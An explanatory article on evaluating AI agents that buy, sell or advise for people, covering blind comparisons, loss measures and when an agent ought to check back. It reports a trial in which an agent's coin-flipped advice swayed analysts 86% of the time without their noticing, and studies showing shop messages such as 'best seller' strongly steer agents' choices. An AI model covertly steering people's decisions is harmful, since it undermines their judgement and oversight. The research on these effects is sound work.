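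Fairness ratings are a poor way to detect a weak agent. A deal can be fair to both sides even if another agent would have got a better one, and few people who see a $20 price could tell that it might have been $17.50.

The survey also asked participants to rank their four bundles, each made up of everything their agent had bought and sold in one market. Ranking is a better test because people compare the outcomes directly. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus bundle higher and 11 ranked their Haiku bundle higher.

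If the model made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. But 28 people are too few to rule out a difference. The 95% range for the share who prefer the Opus bundle runs from about 42% to 76%. If the true share were 61%, as in this sample, Anthropic would have needed about 160 people for an 80% chance of detecting the preference.

The ratings didn't show the disadvantage that was clear from the prices, though a larger survey might have. Participants liked the experiment, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service. They could have enjoyed the agent's haggling style (one had asked for a weary cowboy), getting good deals, or getting rid of clutter.

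A test of taste can miss whether a person needs an item, as the duplicate snowboard shows. If the buyer had ranked ten snowboards, his own model would probably have come near the top, and his agent would have scored well for putting it there, even though he didn't need another. Anthropic notes that the interviews didn't always bring out much detail and that nobody could correct an agent during the trading.

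### Why approval afterwards is weak evidence

Someone who approves an agent's purchase has usually seen only what it bought and perhaps heard its reasons for buying it. Those reasons can be persuasive even when the purchase was a bad one.

People usually assume that experts who delegate work to an agent still make the important decisions, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). The company tested this assumption in a randomized trial it published in October 2026. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin describe how 50 analysts worked with an AI coding agent to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each analyst then recommended either expanding the programme or ending it.

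Along the way they faced four decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the list:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| how to measure success | yield per hectare | yield per unit of operating cost |
| how to compare farms | adjust for differences in levels | compare changes over time |
| which farms to include | all members of the cooperative | only farms enrolled in the programme |
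| how to weight the farms | equally | by production |

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that option to analysts who didn't know about the coin flip. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

The agent would therefore have scored 86% if judged by how often analysts accepted its advice, even though the advice was picked by coin flip.

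Another coin flip determined which final recommendation the agent favoured. This had a smaller effect, about 17 percentage points, which could have been chance (p = 0.069). But the agent's positions on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always predicting the more common one. Herdagdelen and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the 86% result. Still, it suggests that an agent can influence a result through the steps leading up to it, even if the person makes the last decision alone.

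In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), some analysts had already taken a position when the agent argued for the other option, and they switched in 60% of these cases. Asking the analysts about the agent's influence wouldn't have revealed much of it, since more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

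The trial doesn't show that the analysts made mistakes, since both options were reasonable. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and many probably had no opinion about yield measures until the agent offered one. Readers are likely to have firmer views about novels. Approval should be the weakest evidence of what someone prefers for unfamiliar purchases, such as a first pair of hiking boots, which are also the ones people most want help with.

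The agent's instructions to favour one option were also artificial, but KIberblick reports that an agent without such instructions chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In ordinary use, then, a model may push nearly everyone towards the same options, and this would be hard to notice because nobody would see the others chosen.

People deny other kinds of influence as well. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups equally, but unlike the students, the estate agents largely didn't admit it.

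### How a shop can change an agent's choice

An agent may infer a preference correctly but then respond too strongly to how a shop presents its products. Cherep, Ma and colleagues tested this at MIT with 17 models and more than 80,000 trials in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025). An agent visited the pages of two similar products on a simulated shopping site and put one in the cart. The researchers' software could change the pages the agent saw, for example by adding "This product is a best seller!" under a title. Thirty people also made 50 choices each between the same pairs.

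The table shows by how many percentage points each feature raised the chance of choosing a product:

| Who chose | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Added message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| people | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |

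Averaged over the four features, the effect was about 7 points for people and between 13 and 31 for the models. GPT-4.1 Nano, a very small model, almost always took whichever product it saw first. Ratings had the largest effect on the other three models in the table. Price came second for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and the added message came second for Claude Sonnet 4. When the two products had the same rating and price, the added messages had a much larger effect, which rose from 13 to 53 points for GPT-5. The most effective message described a product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site.

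A strong response can be reasonable. The agents in the main experiment knew nothing about their user's preferences, so buying the better-rated of two similar products was a sensible default. Some of the messages also contained useful information, such as an offer of two items for the price of one. Favoring a product because it was on the first page the agent opened is much harder to defend, since its position doesn't affect how well it suits the user. All 17 models are now out of date, so the sizes of the effects may be different in newer models.

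Cherep and colleagues also gave six of the models a short description of the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget." Agents told that the user cared about price nearly always bought the cheaper product, and ratings influenced them much less. An agent could therefore learn a real preference but greatly exaggerate its strength. For example, a reader who mentions in an interview that she is trying to spend less on books might get a dull book because it cost 50 cents less than one she would have loved.

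A ranking test that presents the ten books as a plain list of titles wouldn't detect either problem. An experimenter could show an agent the same books in several orders, with and without sales messages, and count how often its choice changes. The reader's taste stays the same, so a choice that depends on the order or on an empty slogan doesn't reflect that taste.

### Comparing picks without labels

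A more direct test is to have the person choose between the agent's pick and another one, without knowing which is which. What the result shows depends on where the other pick comes from:

| The other pick | What it shows if people tend to prefer the agent's pick |
| --- | --- |
| a random option | the agent chooses better than chance |
| the same model's choice without the interview | the interview improved the choice |
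| another agent's choice | this agent serves people better than the other one |

The two picks should appear in random order, with descriptions of the same length and style. The agent shouldn't explain its choice, or the test would partly measure how well the agent argues.

Random picks are easy to beat, so the comparison with the generic choice matters more. If 60% of people would prefer the agent's pick to the generic one when the two differ, an experiment would need about 194 people for an 80% chance of detecting that preference. If both methods chose the same book for 40% of participants, those people would have nothing to compare, and the experiment would need about 323. The experimenter should also report how often the picks match, because if they match for nearly everyone, the interview rarely affects what people receive.

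Project Deal's bundle rankings compared two models blind. Rusak and colleagues ran a similar test in which people chose among tasks without knowing which procedure had assigned each one. Neither experiment included a generic agent that bargained without information from the interviews, so neither shows how much the interviews contributed.

### What the person would have chosen

The experimenter can also have people choose for themselves before they see the agent's pick. The person and the agent must choose from the same options at the same prices.

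In a market with 500 listings, people won't look through everything, which is why they might want an agent. The experimenter could show each person about ten listings, including one the agent bought and some it passed over. Buying nothing should also be an option, and the man with the duplicate snowboard would presumably have chosen it even though he liked the board.

An agent's choice may differ from the person's because the agent found a better option that the person would have overlooked. A blind comparison between the two choices can detect this. If people usually prefer the agent's choice to their own, the agent has done more than imitate them.

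Some mistakes appear only after use. A month after the exchange, the experimenter could ask a reader whether she finished the book and whether she would still swap it for another on the list. These answers also need a comparison group, such as readers randomly given the generic pick, because most people might finish a popular thriller whoever picked it. A follow-up at the end of winter could show whether anyone had used the second snowboard.

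### Counting what mistakes cost

All these tests can count wins and losses, but a person who delegates cares about their size. For each choice, the loss is

loss = (value − price) of the best available option − (value − price) of the chosen option

The average loss per choice allows a fair comparison between agents that make many small mistakes and agents that make a few large ones. An agent that gets 98 of 100 purchases right but wastes $400 on a flight the user can't take does more harm than one that makes ten $2 mistakes. The results should also list the largest losses separately, because an average over thousands of cheap purchases can hide them.

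The difficulty is measuring value, because the prices people name can contradict their choices, as they did in the experiments with bets. An experimenter could estimate values from prices, estimate them again from choices between a book and a sum of money, and check whether the same agent scores higher both times.

Companies have begun to test shopping agents by what they buy. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) describes an experiment in which Visa asked 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Other AI agents played the shoppers. Each had a list of needs, such as a television that works with a child's games console and comes with a 30-day return window, but mentioned only some of them at first. A purchase counted as a success if it met the shopper's needs.

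The agents succeeded about 57% of the time. The two best, which ran on models from Google and Meta, reached 82%, and a Claude agent came third with 76%. Each agent made only 15 shopping trips, so the six-point gap amounts to about one trip and doesn't show which agent is better.

Visa's test rewards an agent for finding out what it doesn't know, which Project Deal's agents couldn't do once trading began. But the shoppers in Visa's test had fixed lists of needs, and an agent either met every need or failed. A television with the wrong return policy counted as a failure just like one that wouldn't connect to the console, although most families would mind the connection problem far more.

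### When an agent should check back

An agent can avoid some losses by asking its person before it acts. It should ask when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of asking. The expected gain is

gain = Σ P(answer) × (expected value of the best action after that answer) − (expected value of the best action now)

The sum is over all possible answers. The formula resembles the one for information gain in an interview, but it measures value instead of uncertainty. An answer that wouldn't change what the agent does has no value, even if it reveals a lot about the person.

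For a choice between two books, the calculation is simple. If the agent is right with probability p, the better book is worth a certain amount more than the other, and the person's answer is reliable, the gain is (1 − p) times that amount:

| Chance that the agent is right | Books differ by $2 | Books differ by $10 | Books differ by $100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 61% | $0.78 | $3.90 | $39 |
| 80% | $0.40 | $2.00 | $20 |
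| 95% | $0.10 | $0.50 | $5 |

If an interruption takes $1 worth of the reader's time and attention, the agent should ask in five of these nine cases. An agent that gets 61% of pairs right, the accuracy Anthropic found in Project Swap, should still not ask when little depends on the answer, while one that is 95% sure should ask when the stakes are high.

Asking can be worthwhile even when acting immediately has a positive expected benefit. Suppose an agent finds a snowboard for $60. The snowboard is worth $100 to a user who needs one and $10 to a user who already has one, and the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its user has one. If it buys without asking, the expected benefit is 0.8 × $40 − 0.2 × $50 = $22. If it asks first and buys only when the user needs one, the expected benefit is 0.8 × $40 = $32. Asking adds $10 to the expected benefit, and the user could answer in a second.

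People's answers can also be wrong. If the reader answers wrongly 8% of the time, asking about two books that differ by $10 is worth $3.10 instead of $3.90 to an agent that is right 61% of the time. If the agent is right 95% of the time, an answer that contradicts it is more likely to be a mistake than a correction. The agent would do better on average to ignore that answer, so the question has no value. Another reason not to ask is that few people would tolerate being asked and then ignored.

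The rule works only if the agent's probabilities are accurate. If it assigns a 95% probability to its prediction about a pair, but such predictions are right only 61% of the time, it will value the answer at $0.50 instead of $3.90 and won't ask. Models that fill gaps in a conversation with assumptions are especially likely to make this mistake. A question also has little value if the person has no preference yet and would answer at random, so the agent may need to describe the books first.

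Letting people decide when the agent should check back may not solve the problem, since Ellis and Huang found that people often misjudge how best to instruct an agent. Asking for approval every time is no safeguard either. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that a human overseer doesn't make oversight reliable, and that extended use of AI systems can weaken the skills oversight requires. Someone who gets 30 requests a day may approve them all without reading them. Each request can therefore leave the person with less attention for the next one. In a market, asking also risks losing the offer to someone else while the agent waits.

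The way an agent asks about a preference affects the answer it gets. "I found a wonderful historical novel, shall I take it?" encourages the person to say yes. The agent could instead describe two books even-handedly, in random order, and ask which one the person prefers before revealing its own choice. KIberblick reports similar suggestions from the analysts' trial, such as having the agent give the best argument for each option or ask for the person's own view first.

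An experimenter can test whether an agent asks questions when it should by scoring it on the value of what it obtains, minus the prices it pays and a penalty for each question. The agent would lose points for buying a duplicate snowboard without asking, and also for wasting its person's time with a question about every paperback.
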